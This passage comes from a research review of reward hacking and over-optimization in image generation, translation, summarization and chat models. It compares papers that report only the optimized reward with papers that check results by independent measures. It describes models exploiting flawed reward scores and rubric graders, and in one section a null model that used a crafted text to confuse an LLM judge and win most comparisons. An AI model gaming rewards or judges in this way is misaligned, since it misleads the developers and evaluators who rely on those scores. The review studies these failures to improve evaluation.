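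The table below shows how six papers handled the problem. Four came up in searches for work on reward optimization: *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) and *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025). The last two rows are the robotics papers described above, included for contrast. The table illustrates practice and can't be used to estimate a rate. Several of these papers are about flawed rewards, so they had more reason than most to add a second measure.

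| Paper | What the method optimized | Other measures | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization* | Score from text-recognition software | Three evaluators used only at test time | One author judged images for 30 prompts |
| *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* | Reward model that guides the choice of words | A second reward model, trained on other preference data | None in this test |
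| *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* | Reshaped score from a reward model | Two LLM judges | Two authors judged 200 examples |
| *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* | Preferences between a model's own answers | Average reward, win rate and a chat benchmark | None in this test |
| Muslimani and Taylor | Reward learned from preferences | The simulator's correct reward | 16 participants gave training feedback |
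| Kharyal and colleagues | Reward learned from ratings | The simulator's correct reward | 8 participants gave training feedback |

The image-generation paper in the first row separates reward from test most clearly. Its reward came from software that reads text in images, while the three outside evaluators model human taste, so they are unlikely to share its errors. The human study is much weaker, because it used only the first 30 prompts of the test set and one author made each judgment once. Without ties, a method has to win at least 21 of the 30 comparisons for the result to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Even if a method won clearly, someone without a stake in the result might have chosen different images.

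Evaluating with a second reward model is cheaper than using human judges, but the results are harder to interpret. In the paper on inference-time alignment, the new method's gains were smaller when the guiding and evaluating models differed more in how they rated answers. The paper attributes this to a difference in preferences, since the two models learned from different people. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the guiding model had errors that the evaluating model didn't share, and the two scores alone can't distinguish these explanations.

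For the paper on reward hacking, two authors judged 200 examples to check an LLM judge. One preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer in 70.0% of cases and the other in 71.5%, close to the judge's 68.5%. On individual examples, they agreed with the judge only about 75% of the time, but that was nearly as often as they agreed with each other (78%). All 200 examples came from training runs of the paper's own method, so the check supports the judge's average for that method but doesn't show that the judge would rank it correctly against a rival whose answers have different faults.

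*Reward-aware Preference Optimization* shows why authors may come to prefer the reward, with its smoother and more convenient curve, over an outside test. Average reward and win rate rose clearly during training, while scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench fluctuated a lot. The authors took this as a sign that their own measures were better suited to comparing training methods. But a reward being optimized should rise smoothly whether or not the answers improve, so smoothness is weak evidence that it measures the right thing, even if the benchmark may have been noisy.

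### A count that would answer the question

For a proper count, researchers would list every paper from chosen conferences and years that trains a model on a reward or uses a reward to select outputs, then draw a random sample. With 400 papers, a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the researchers used an automatic filter as unreliable as the one Mei and colleagues used, they would need to draw about 500 papers to get 400 that qualify.

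For each paper, coders would record the main claim, every reward that influenced the system, and every measure in the results. The list of rewards should include any score used to filter training data or choose a version of the model, because these uses are easy to miss. Coders would mark each measure as the optimized reward, a related metric, or an independent measure. They would also note how many people judged outputs and whether those people were authors.

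If coders checked only whether a paper's reported metric matches the reward it optimized, and didn't record its main claim, they would group a mathematics paper that claims only more correct final answers with a paper that cites a chat assistant's higher reward as proof of helpfulness. The study should therefore publish both the share of papers that report only the optimized reward and the share that do so while claiming an improvement the reward doesn't measure.

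At least two people should code each paper independently, because these judgments are difficult. After weeks of training, the annotators working with Mei and colleagues matched the lead authors on 81% of yes-or-no questions. Those questions were mostly about whether a paper mentioned something, which is easier to judge than whether two metrics share errors. Mistakes matter most if the practice is rare. If coders misjudge one paper in ten in each direction, a practice found in 10% of papers will seem to occur in 18%.

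Even a perfect count would show only how common the practice is. To measure how much it inflates results, researchers would have to take a random sample of the papers, obtain outputs from the trained models and their baselines, and have new judges compare them without knowing which model produced which.

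## Tests with a second measure in image generation

Researchers who train image generators can choose from many automatic scores, so they can train on one and check the result with others. Several teams have done this, and some have also asked people to compare the images. Four rewards come up repeatedly:

- HPS (Human Preference Score) predicts how much people will like an image. Its developers took CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a text, and trained it further on human choices between images.
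- PickScore also builds on CLIP but uses a different collection of human choices.
- An object detector, such as Grounding DINO, locates the objects that the prompt asks for. The GenEval benchmark uses a detector to check their number, colour and position.
- Text recognition software reads the words in an image and counts the errors. If a sign should read "OPEN" and one letter is wrong, the reward is 0.75.

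### One reward, eight metrics

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. The rewards were HPS, the detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a language model with image input that judges whether an image matches its prompt. They tracked eight metrics during training. HPS, PickScore, an aesthetic score and DeQA (which rates distortions and damaged detail) mainly measure how good an image looks. Grounding DINO, ORM and VQAScore measure how well it matches the prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

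Each reward mostly raised metrics of its own kind. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but lowered scores for matching the prompt. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward didn't rise consistently under any reward. The PickScore result is surprising because its design is so similar to that of HPS.

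Training on HPS produced over-saturated colours, while training on the detector or ORM produced simple scenes built around the requested objects. All the trained models also produced structural defects, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, moderate gains, but the unrealistic colours and structural defects remained.

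To test whether the metrics penalize such defects, the team collected 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair came from the same prompt, but human annotators had found defects in only one of them.

| Metric | Clean image scored higher | Tie | Defective image scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 |
| ImageReward (another preference model) | 133 | 7 | 62 |
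| Object detector | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 |

Choosing at random would pick the clean image about 101 times, with a 95% range of roughly 87 to 115. The counts for HPS and DeQA fall within that range. The count for the aesthetic score falls below it, so this measure tended to score the defective images higher. The detector usually gave both images the same score, but it was right in 46 of the 59 pairs where the scores differed. These results help explain why combining HPS with the detector helped only partly, since combining two rewards can cancel errors they don't share but doesn't add a penalty for defects that neither penalizes.

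Hong and colleagues also built a reward, ArtifactReward, by tuning a language model's instructions on about 200 images with and without defects. It scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs, but the comparison favours it because the team tuned it for this task.

### The same models on other benchmarks

The trained models look better on WISE, a separate benchmark that uses GPT-4o to grade images for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics. Many of its prompts require some knowledge. For example, a request for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce mooncakes. The team also used EvalAlign, which grades how faithfully an image reflects reality or its prompt. The table gives results for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

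| Training reward | WISE realism, small | WISE realism, large | WISE total, small | WISE total, large | EvalAlign, small | EvalAlign, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.355 | 0.547 | 0.278 | 0.469 | 0.764 | 0.869 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.475 | 0.359 | 0.451 | 0.757 | 0.854 |
| Detector | 0.410 | 0.517 | 0.329 | 0.469 | 0.783 | 0.896 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.580 | 0.370 | 0.485 | 0.756 | 0.861 |
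| HPS and detector | 0.481 | 0.570 | 0.379 | 0.516 | 0.784 | 0.896 |

Every reward improved the small model's realism and its total on WISE, despite the defects and the falling metrics. If the WISE scores are accurate, this wasn't reward hacking in the strict sense, which requires a result worse than the starting model's. With the large model, HPS training lowered both realism and the total, and detector training lowered realism. The large model may have had less to gain, since it started with more realistic images than any of these rewards produced in the small one. EvalAlign scores fell for HPS and ORM at both sizes, but chance could explain drops this small.

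Some of the mismatch between metrics may be an ordinary trade-off, although Hong and colleagues treat it as direct evidence of reward hacking. HPS and a detector measure different things, so a model can get better at making attractive scenes and worse at placing objects without exploiting a flaw in either score. The 202 pairs are stronger evidence because they show that the rewards fail to penalize errors that people can see.

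An independent measure therefore also has to test what the paper claims. A detector shares few errors with HPS, but it can't show whether images became more attractive. GPT-4o's grades cover more of what people want from an image, and GPT-4o wasn't used in training. But GPT-4o could miss a warped racket too, and nobody tested it on the 202 pairs. The difference between the two model sizes is another reason for caution, since a team that tested only the small model would have concluded that HPS training improves realism.

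### Rising scores and worsening images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained another generator, FLUX.1-dev, with HPS as the reward. The score kept rising as the images got worse, and image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe over-saturation. When they trained with UnifiedReward instead, the score rose while the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

The researchers checked quality with PickScore, ImageReward and an aesthetic score, which they call independent because they hadn't trained on them. After HPS training, all three rose slightly: PickScore from 22.42 to 22.62, ImageReward from 1.27 to 1.34, and the aesthetic score from 6.13 to 6.20. Those scores alone would have made the training look like a modest success. But the model's score fell from 62.9 to 59.3 on GenEval and from 61.3 to 58.8 on UniGenBench, a new benchmark from the same team that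 uses the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to check each image against specific requirements.

These three scores are better described as related metrics because, like HPS, they predict people's taste in images, and some also build on CLIP. Such models can share errors. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven scorers, including versions of HPS, PickScore and ImageReward, and found signs that preference models had picked up a bias towards attractive faces from their human raters. The bias was weaker in ImageReward, whose annotation instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste. If a generator learns to make faces more attractive, several of these scores could rise even when the prompt didn't ask for a better-looking person.

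A similar preference can put people into images where they don't belong. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) describes a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a round snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, a later version of HPS, added a person and still got a high HPSv3 score. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) reports the same problem with a different reward model, along with a drift towards anime when the prompt didn't specify a realistic style. In those experiments, PickScore, which the team hadn't trained on, rose with the reward at first but later stalled or fell. A related metric can therefore still be useful, because a fall in its score is strong evidence of a problem. Any errors it shares with the reward would have pushed the score up.

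The results of training on UnifiedReward are harder to explain. The trained model improved on all four quality scores, including UnifiedReward itself, and on all three benchmarks of how well images match the prompt. If the darkening was present when the team computed these scores, none of the seven measures detected it. The evidence for the darkening comes from the team's own inspection of the images, without ratings from outside judges.

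Wang and colleagues blame these failures partly on GRPO, the training algorithm in several of these studies. GRPO generates a group of images for each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Three images with rewards of 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 get adjusted values of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, the same as images with rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Tiny differences in reward that may be pure noise can therefore cause large changes in the model.

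Their remedy replaces each image's reward with the share of comparisons it wins against the others in its group. When they did this with UnifiedReward's scores, the darkening became much weaker. But the explanation seems incomplete, because the three images above would have win rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, which GRPO's adjustment would again turn into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Win rates may help for another reason, perhaps by limiting the influence of a single extreme score.

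### Equal scores, different images

*The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that two models can score the same on a reward and still differ clearly to human viewers. The paper compares two ways of training the image generator Stable Diffusion 3. The first, Flow-GRPO, trains against a fixed reward (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Flow-GRPO*). The second, the team's own Adv-GRPO, uses reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger generator. When Stable Diffusion 3's images start to score higher on average than the references, Adv-GRPO retrains the reward model to rank the references higher. A text-recognition reward can't be retrained this way, so the team added a second reward for similarity to the reference images.

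Training on PickScore raised the score from 21.70 to 22.82 with Flow-GRPO and to 22.78 with Adv-GRPO. Training on text recognition raised accuracy from 0.58 to 0.91 with both methods. A results table with only these rewards would have shown a tie. But people preferred Adv-GRPO's images to Flow-GRPO's in 70.0% of comparisons for quality after training on PickScore, and in 85.3% for aesthetics after training on text recognition. They also rated Flow-GRPO's images below the starting model's on quality with either reward, and on aesthetics with text recognition. Adv-GRPO also lowered image quality somewhat from the starting model's when trained on PickScore.

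These win rates need some checking because the paper describes the study behind them inconsistently. It highlights them from a study of quality, aesthetics and match with the prompt. The introduction attributes the 70.0% to aesthetics, but the abstract and the results section attribute it to quality. The main text describes 12 experts judging 100 prompts in each of ten comparisons between models, for a total of 12,000 judgments, while the appendix describes 100 questions in total with three judgments each, for a total of 300.

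The team more likely ran the larger study, because the smaller one would leave only 30 judgments per comparison, and no number of wins out of 30 gives 85.3% (25 wins make 83.3% and 26 make 86.7%). With 100 prompts, the margin of error on a 70% win rate is about nine percentage points even if each prompt counts only once, so the preference for Adv-GRPO is clear. In the smaller study, 70% would mean 21 wins, which is barely statistically significant even if three judgments of the same two images counted as independent. The main remaining weakness is that the team ran the study on its own method.

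*HPSv3++* (2026) trained the same generator with the same settings on either HPSv3 or a new reward, HPSv3++. Each reward would probably have favoured the model trained on it, so a fair comparison needed another measure. Twelve human annotators compared the two models' images for 100 prompts and preferred the HPSv3++ model's image 77.5% of the time.

### Diversity without a KL penalty

Liu and colleagues tested Flow-GRPO with and without a KL penalty, which keeps a model near its starting point. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three rewards and used several quality and preference metrics to score the images it made from a separate set of varied prompts.

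| Training reward | KL penalty | Trained reward, before → after | DeQA | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 | 5.39 |
| GenEval | No | 0.63 → 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 4.93 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.63 → 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 5.25 |
| Text recognition | No | 0.59 → 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 5.13 |
| Text recognition | Yes | 0.59 → 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 5.32 |
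| PickScore | No | 21.72 → 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 6.15 |
| PickScore | Yes | 21.72 → 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 5.92 |

When GenEval or text recognition was the reward, training without the penalty lowered both image quality and the scores on the quality metrics. With PickScore as the reward, every quality metric improved even without the penalty, but the images converged on a single style, and different seeds produced nearly identical pictures for the same prompt.

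Liu and colleagues suggest that the metrics held up because they overlap with PickScore. That may explain why quality seemed unharmed, but the loss of diversity went unnoticed because all these metrics score one image at a time. A model that produces the same good picture every time gets the same average as one that produces many different good pictures. Even perfect human ratings of single images would have missed the collapse. To detect it, researchers have to generate several images for each prompt and measure how much they differ.

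The penalty barely reduced the trained reward, although training took longer. This differs from the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues on language models, where a KL penalty worked like early stopping. However, Mao and colleagues' Flow-GRPO run with a penalty reached only 21.84 on PickScore, barely above the starting model, and 0.80 on text recognition. They may have trained for too few iterations (about 1,000) or used too strong a penalty.

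### Gains that carried over

Some gains extend to measures unlike the reward. Liu and colleagues trained a model on GenEval with a KL penalty, using a reward from an object detector. ImageReward and UnifiedReward also rose, while DeQA and the aesthetic score fell slightly. After training on 60 kinds of object, the model's score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on scenes with two to four objects, its accuracy with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. These last two tests rule out memorized prompts as the explanation, but they rely on the same kind of detector as the reward and could share its errors.

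*DynEval* (2026) shows that GenEval's detector often misses plainly visible objects. *EPIC* (2026), on a method for steering image generation, used GPT-5.5 to review 227 of its images that GenEval had marked as failures, and GPT-5.5 judged 190 of them correct. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) found such a large gap between GenEval and human preference that it no longer uses GenEval as a main test. Incorrect failure marks lower a good model's score, so they don't inflate results by themselves. But a model trained on GenEval can raise its score by drawing objects in ways that the detector recognizes more easily. A rise from 0.63 to 0.95 could include some of this effect, along with real progress in counting and placing objects.

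Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) report broader gains in *dFlowGRPO*. They trained the generator FUDOKI on PickScore without a KL penalty, raising that score from 20.87 to 23.00. HPSv3, ImageReward, UnifiedReward, DeQA and the aesthetic score also rose. Most of these are related metrics that predict human taste, so their agreement adds little evidence, and the same pattern appeared in Flow-GRPO when diversity fell. DeQA is a somewhat better check because it focuses on distortions, although it did no better than chance on the 202 pairs.

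Their GenEval experiment is more convincing. Training on the detector-based reward, again without a penalty, improved five learned scores and slightly lowered only the aesthetic score. Under similar conditions, Flow-GRPO had worsened all of its quality metrics. FUDOKI may have done better because it had more room to improve. Wan and colleagues ran it without classifier-free guidance, a common setting that makes images follow the prompt more closely. It started at 0.61 on GenEval, while its developers had reported 0.77 with guidance. Half of the rise to 0.93 therefore only brought FUDOKI up to the score it had already reached with guidance.

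*Pref-GRPO* also reports results on measures that aren't preference models. Its final method raised the UniGenBench score from 61.3 to 69.5 and the GenEval score from 62.9 to 70.5. To check Gemini, the UniGenBench judge, Wang and colleagues had five people assess 400 individual requirements. Gemini's judgments matched the majority's 83% of the time. These results make it unlikely that the improvement comes only from errors the measures share with the reward, although the training prompts came from the same automatic process as the test prompts.

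In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the preference reward with one based on DINO, a general vision model, and trained the new reward to tell reference images from generated ones. Text-recognition accuracy rose from 0.59 to 0.69 and GenEval from 0.61 to 0.69, though neither was used as the reward. People also preferred the new images to the starting model's, choosing them for aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons and favouring them on quality and match with the prompt. The reference images came from Qwen-Image, so the generator was probably learning to imitate a better model.

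## Tests with a second measure in translation, summarization and open-ended text

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a test of whether reinforcement learning could improve the neural network Google was building for its translation service. The team first trained the network to imitate human translations, then rewarded it for sharing sequences of one to four words with a reference translation. This reward is closely related to BLEU, and the team stopped training when BLEU on validation data stopped rising.

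For English to French, reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters scored 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was 4.46 before this training and 4.44 after it. An older system had a BLEU of 37.0 and a human score of 3.87, so the switch to a neural network had added 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 points of human score. At that rate, the further 0.81 points of BLEU should have raised the human score by about 0.14. Chance could hide such a small difference. Wu and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, that people may not notice so small a gain in BLEU, or that BLEU may not match quality as people see it. They reported the mismatch in their abstract and left reinforcement learning out of their tests on production data.

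The same paper shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate a gain. The team had tuned two settings that discourage short or incomplete translations. On validation data, reinforcement learning added 0.8 points of BLEU with these settings and 1.7 without them, because the reward also partly discouraged such translations. For translation into German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the validation data that the team used to decide when to stop training, but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test data.

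Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found a much larger mismatch. Their reward was a version of ROUGE, a family of metrics for how much wording a summary shares with one written by a person. They compared three summarizers on news articles. For 100 of the articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-L (the reward) | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
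|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human summaries | 35.49 | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE reward only | 39.08 | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Imitation and ROUGE reward | 36.90 | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model with the highest ROUGE wrote by far the least readable summaries. One of them, about a motor race, breaks down into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, higher than the other two models' summaries of the same article.

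Paulus and colleagues discuss this openly in the paper, but their abstract is misleading. It gives the score of 41.16 and then says that people also judged the model's summaries to be better, without making clear that the score came from the model trained on ROUGE alone and the human judgment was of the model trained on both objectives. A later paper on the same task, *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), left the ROUGE-only model out of its comparison because its summaries were hard to read. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) suggests that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation metric probably amplifies ROUGE's flaws.

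### Choosing translations with a metric

Pombal and colleagues later studied this problem systematically in translation. A metric M normally computes its score

M(x, h(x), r)

from a source text x, the system's translation h(x) and a reference translation r. Under metric interference, the score becomes

M(x, h(x; M′), r),

because a metric M′ has influenced the translation. M′ may be M itself or a metric that shares its errors. Interference is direct if the metric chooses among finished outputs. It is indirect if the metric changes the model's parameters, for example by selecting training data or serving as a reward.

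To test direct interference, the team had a translation model with 7 billion parameters write 20 candidates for each text. They chose one with minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses a metric to compare each candidate with the others and keeps the one with the highest average score. The baseline was greedy decoding, which adds the most likely next word at each step. These are the results for English to Chinese:

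| How the team chose the translation | COMET | BLEURT | xCOMET | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 87.27 | 43.23 | 44.46 |
| Highest COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 87.95 | 39.75 | 40.21 |
| Highest BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 87.61 | 38.91 | 39.14 |

COMET, BLEURT and xCOMET are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations, while chrF and BLEU only count matching characters or words. Choosing translations by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points but lowered chrF by 3.48 and BLEU by 4.25. Translation researchers have a rule for converting score differences into human preferences. Under that rule, people would prefer the COMET-chosen translations to the greedy ones more than 90% of the time, but Pombal and colleagues warn that interference probably makes this figure too high.

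The neural metrics have similar designs and training data, so they tend to overrate the same candidates, as the second metric did in the best-of-16 example. To detect this, the researchers compared changes in COMET and chrF for individual translations. When they replaced the model with one ten times as large, both metrics moved in the same direction for more than 70% of translations. When they instead kept the small model and chose its output by COMET, about a third of the translations gained on COMET and lost on chrF. Choosing by BLEURT also inflated COMET relative to chrF, but less strongly.

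A related metric does not always reveal the problem. For English to Chinese, choosing translations by COMET lowered BLEURT slightly, which would have alerted a careful team. In the other three translation directions tested, BLEURT rose along with COMET and would have seemed to confirm the gain.

Human judgments from WMT24, the 2024 edition of the main translation contest, showed the same distortion. Unbabel, where several of the researchers worked, entered a system that used COMET to choose its translations. The system ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human judgment.

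Choosing outputs with an LLM judge can also raise the judge's score while other metrics fall. Choosing Chinese-to-English translations with the judge Prometheus 2 raised the Prometheus 2 score from 3.54 to 4.06, but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99.

### Selecting training data

To test indirect interference, the team trained a small model on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for having the highest scores on some metric. For English to Chinese, filtering with CometKiwi, a neural metric that needs no reference translation, raised COMET from 76.78 to 79.28 and BLEU from 21.70 to 26.16. chrF also rose. An improvement is probably real when such different metrics all show it.

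Filtering probably does less harm because the metric isn't used to choose among the test translations, so its errors matter only if the model learns them from the selected examples. A random sample from a large pool is also likely to contain many bad translations, so even a flawed filter can help. But for English to Chinese, each metric gave the highest score to the model trained on data filtered with that metric, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

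Filtering can also make a model much worse. For English to German, filtering with xCOMET raised the xCOMET score from 62.34 to 64.91 but reduced BLEU from 21.03 to 16.17 and COMET from 69.34 to 65.46. A paper that reported only xCOMET would have presented this decline as an improvement.

### Correcting an inflated metric

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which estimates the score an inflated metric would have given without interference. To correct COMET, it trains a model to predict COMET scores from four other metrics, using translations that no metric helped to choose. It then applies the model to the affected system's translations. The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The correction requires no human ratings.

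The team tested MINTADJUST on the WMT24 comparisons that included the COMET-based system. The accuracy measure below is 1 if a metric and people prefer the same system with the same statistical confidence.

| Metric | All comparisons | Comparisons with the strongest systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| xCOMET | 0.8199 | 0.6476 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

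The correction barely changed the overall average and made only a small difference for the strongest systems. It raised accuracy for English to Japanese from 0.548 to 0.602 but lowered it for English to Ukrainian from 0.814 to 0.715. Switching to another neural metric was slightly worse than keeping COMET. One version of MINTADJUST reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 versions the team scored against the same human judgments, so part of its lead could be luck.

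MINTADJUST has a built-in limit because any errors that the other metrics share with COMET carry over into the predicted score.

### When metrics disagree

A good translation can use different words from the reference, so a lower BLEU score doesn't prove that a translation is worse. In *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, for example, Tan, Mitani and colleagues (2025) generated up to 1,024 translations with ordinary language models and kept the one with the highest CometKiwi score. For widely used languages, the neural metrics kept rising with the number of candidates, while BLEU barely changed and eventually fell slightly.

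Human ratings agreed with the neural metrics. Four bilingual annotators rated translations of 50 English passages into Japanese. Choosing from 1,024 candidates instead of taking a single one raised the average rating from 45.7 to 62.2 for the smallest model and from 69.4 to 74.6 for the largest. The reference translations received 73.5. Fifty passages are too few to rank models with similar ratings, but the rating rose for all five model sizes.

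In Icelandic, a language with much less training data, the neural metrics also rose steadily. But BLEU fell for every model except the largest, and many translations contained stretches of unrelated languages such as Chinese. Tan and colleagues conclude that the neural metrics did not detect this. In both experiments, the neural metrics rose without a matching rise in BLEU, and someone had to read the translations to find out that they had improved in the first experiment but contained nonsense in the second.

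Pombal and colleagues expect direct interference to do more harm than indirect interference, but Tan and colleagues' results for English-to-Chinese translation suggest that this depends on the kind of indirect interference. A model with 7 billion parameters had a BLEU of 35.2, which hardly changed when they chose the best of 1,024 outputs. A model of the same size trained by reinforcement learning, with a larger version of CometKiwi as the reward, had a BLEU of only 27.8, although it scored better than the first model on three other neural metrics. Using a metric as a reward may therefore distort results more than using it to filter data or choose outputs.

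The organizers of the 2025 contest faced the same problem. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) combine three neural metrics with scores from two LLM judges. They included the judges partly to reduce the advantage of systems that use a metric to choose their outputs, but some teams had already used the same judging method as a reward. Kocmi and colleagues therefore warn that the automatic scores may be inflated and say the human ranking will replace them.

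For English to Egyptian Arabic, both LLM judges scored Gemini 2.5 Pro above the top-ranked system, while all three neural metrics scored it much lower, and it came eighth. The metrics could differ for other reasons, so this doesn't prove interference. But the automatic ranking also helped determine which systems people would judge, usually 18 per language pair, and it became the official result for the rest. An undervalued system could therefore miss the human evaluation that would have corrected its rank.

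Contestants in translation competitions still choose outputs automatically. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a method that picks a translation through a round-robin vote among the candidates. The method's choices correlate much better with human judgments than those of standard metric-guided methods.

### Length and constant answers

A chat answer has no single reference answer, so developers long relied on an LLM judge to compare answers. In AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark of this kind, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with a baseline model's. Its developers initially didn't correct for length because people also tended to prefer longer answers, but length soon became an easy way to raise the score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that asking the baseline model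 for as much detail as possible gave it a 64.3% win rate against its own ordinary answers, while asking it to be concise reduced the win rate to 22.9%.

Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression. It models the chance that an answer wins as

1 / (1 + e^−(m + l + d)),

where m represents the difference between the two models, l the difference in length, and d the difficulty of the instruction. After fitting the regression to the judge's choices, they set l to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. For example, if m and d are zero and l is 0.8, the longer answer wins 69% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

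After correction, the detailed answers won 51.6% of the time and the concise ones 41.9%. The remaining gap may be fair, since a very short answer can leave out something useful. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by user votes, from 0.94 to 0.98, though chance could explain a difference of this size. The models that lost the most places were open models trained on human preferences, which fits the idea that such training had taught them to exploit the judge's bias toward longer answers.

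The length correction corrects only for the bias it was designed to address. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted "null models" that give the same irrelevant answer to every instruction. Answers that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. But one text designed to confuse the judge won 76.9%, and the length correction raised this to 86.5% because the text was short. The best verified real model scored 57.5% after the same correction. The approach also matched or beat the best real models on two other benchmarks, Arena-Hard-Auto and MT-Bench, although the team designed the text without using those benchmarks' questions.

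This was a deliberate attack on a judge from 2023, and ordinary training might not produce such a text. It still shows that a model can get a high win rate from an LLM judge without answering any questions, which anyone would have noticed by reading a few of the outputs.

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, many researchers now use rubrics, which are lists of specific criteria for each prompt. HealthBench, for example, has 5,000 medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. Other rubrics cover law, finance, writing and agent tasks. An LLM judge, or grader, decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Each criterion has a weight, and the score is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and third scores 0.7.

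Developers also use these scores as rewards, usually with a single grader. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cites studies in which single LLM judges still favoured longer answers or changed their verdicts when the answers were reordered. It proposes using a group of judges to provide the reward instead. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among the ways to exploit a rubric grader.

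Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways a rubric reward can mislead. The grader can credit criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric can leave out something important. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three models that played no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then checked the results.

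### Grader error

To measure grader error, the team compared the model's answers every 25 training steps and identified the criteria that had newly earned it credit. They then calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Training run | Grader's agreement with the panel before training | New credit that the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, weak grader | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
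| Medical, strong grader | 92.1% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | 19–28% throughout |

These percentages apply only to new credit, not to the whole reward. Some of the rise may reflect slower learning, because the grader's ordinary mistakes account for a larger share of new credit once a model has few real gains left to make. But in the medical run with the weak grader, the panel's scores also fell late in training. They rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450 while the reward kept rising. The panel still scored the model higher than at the start, so this was over-optimization but not reward hacking in the strict sense.

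HealthBench scores followed a similar path. With the weak grader, they rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by the end, losing 19% of the gain (the paper says 25%). With the strong grader, they reached 0.319 and hardly declined. In larger models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, the rejected share of new medical credit also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

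Most of the mistakes were simple ones, in which graders gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion, implied a required statement without making it, or mentioned the right topic without the specific claim. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but it wrongly gave credit only about a seventh as many times.

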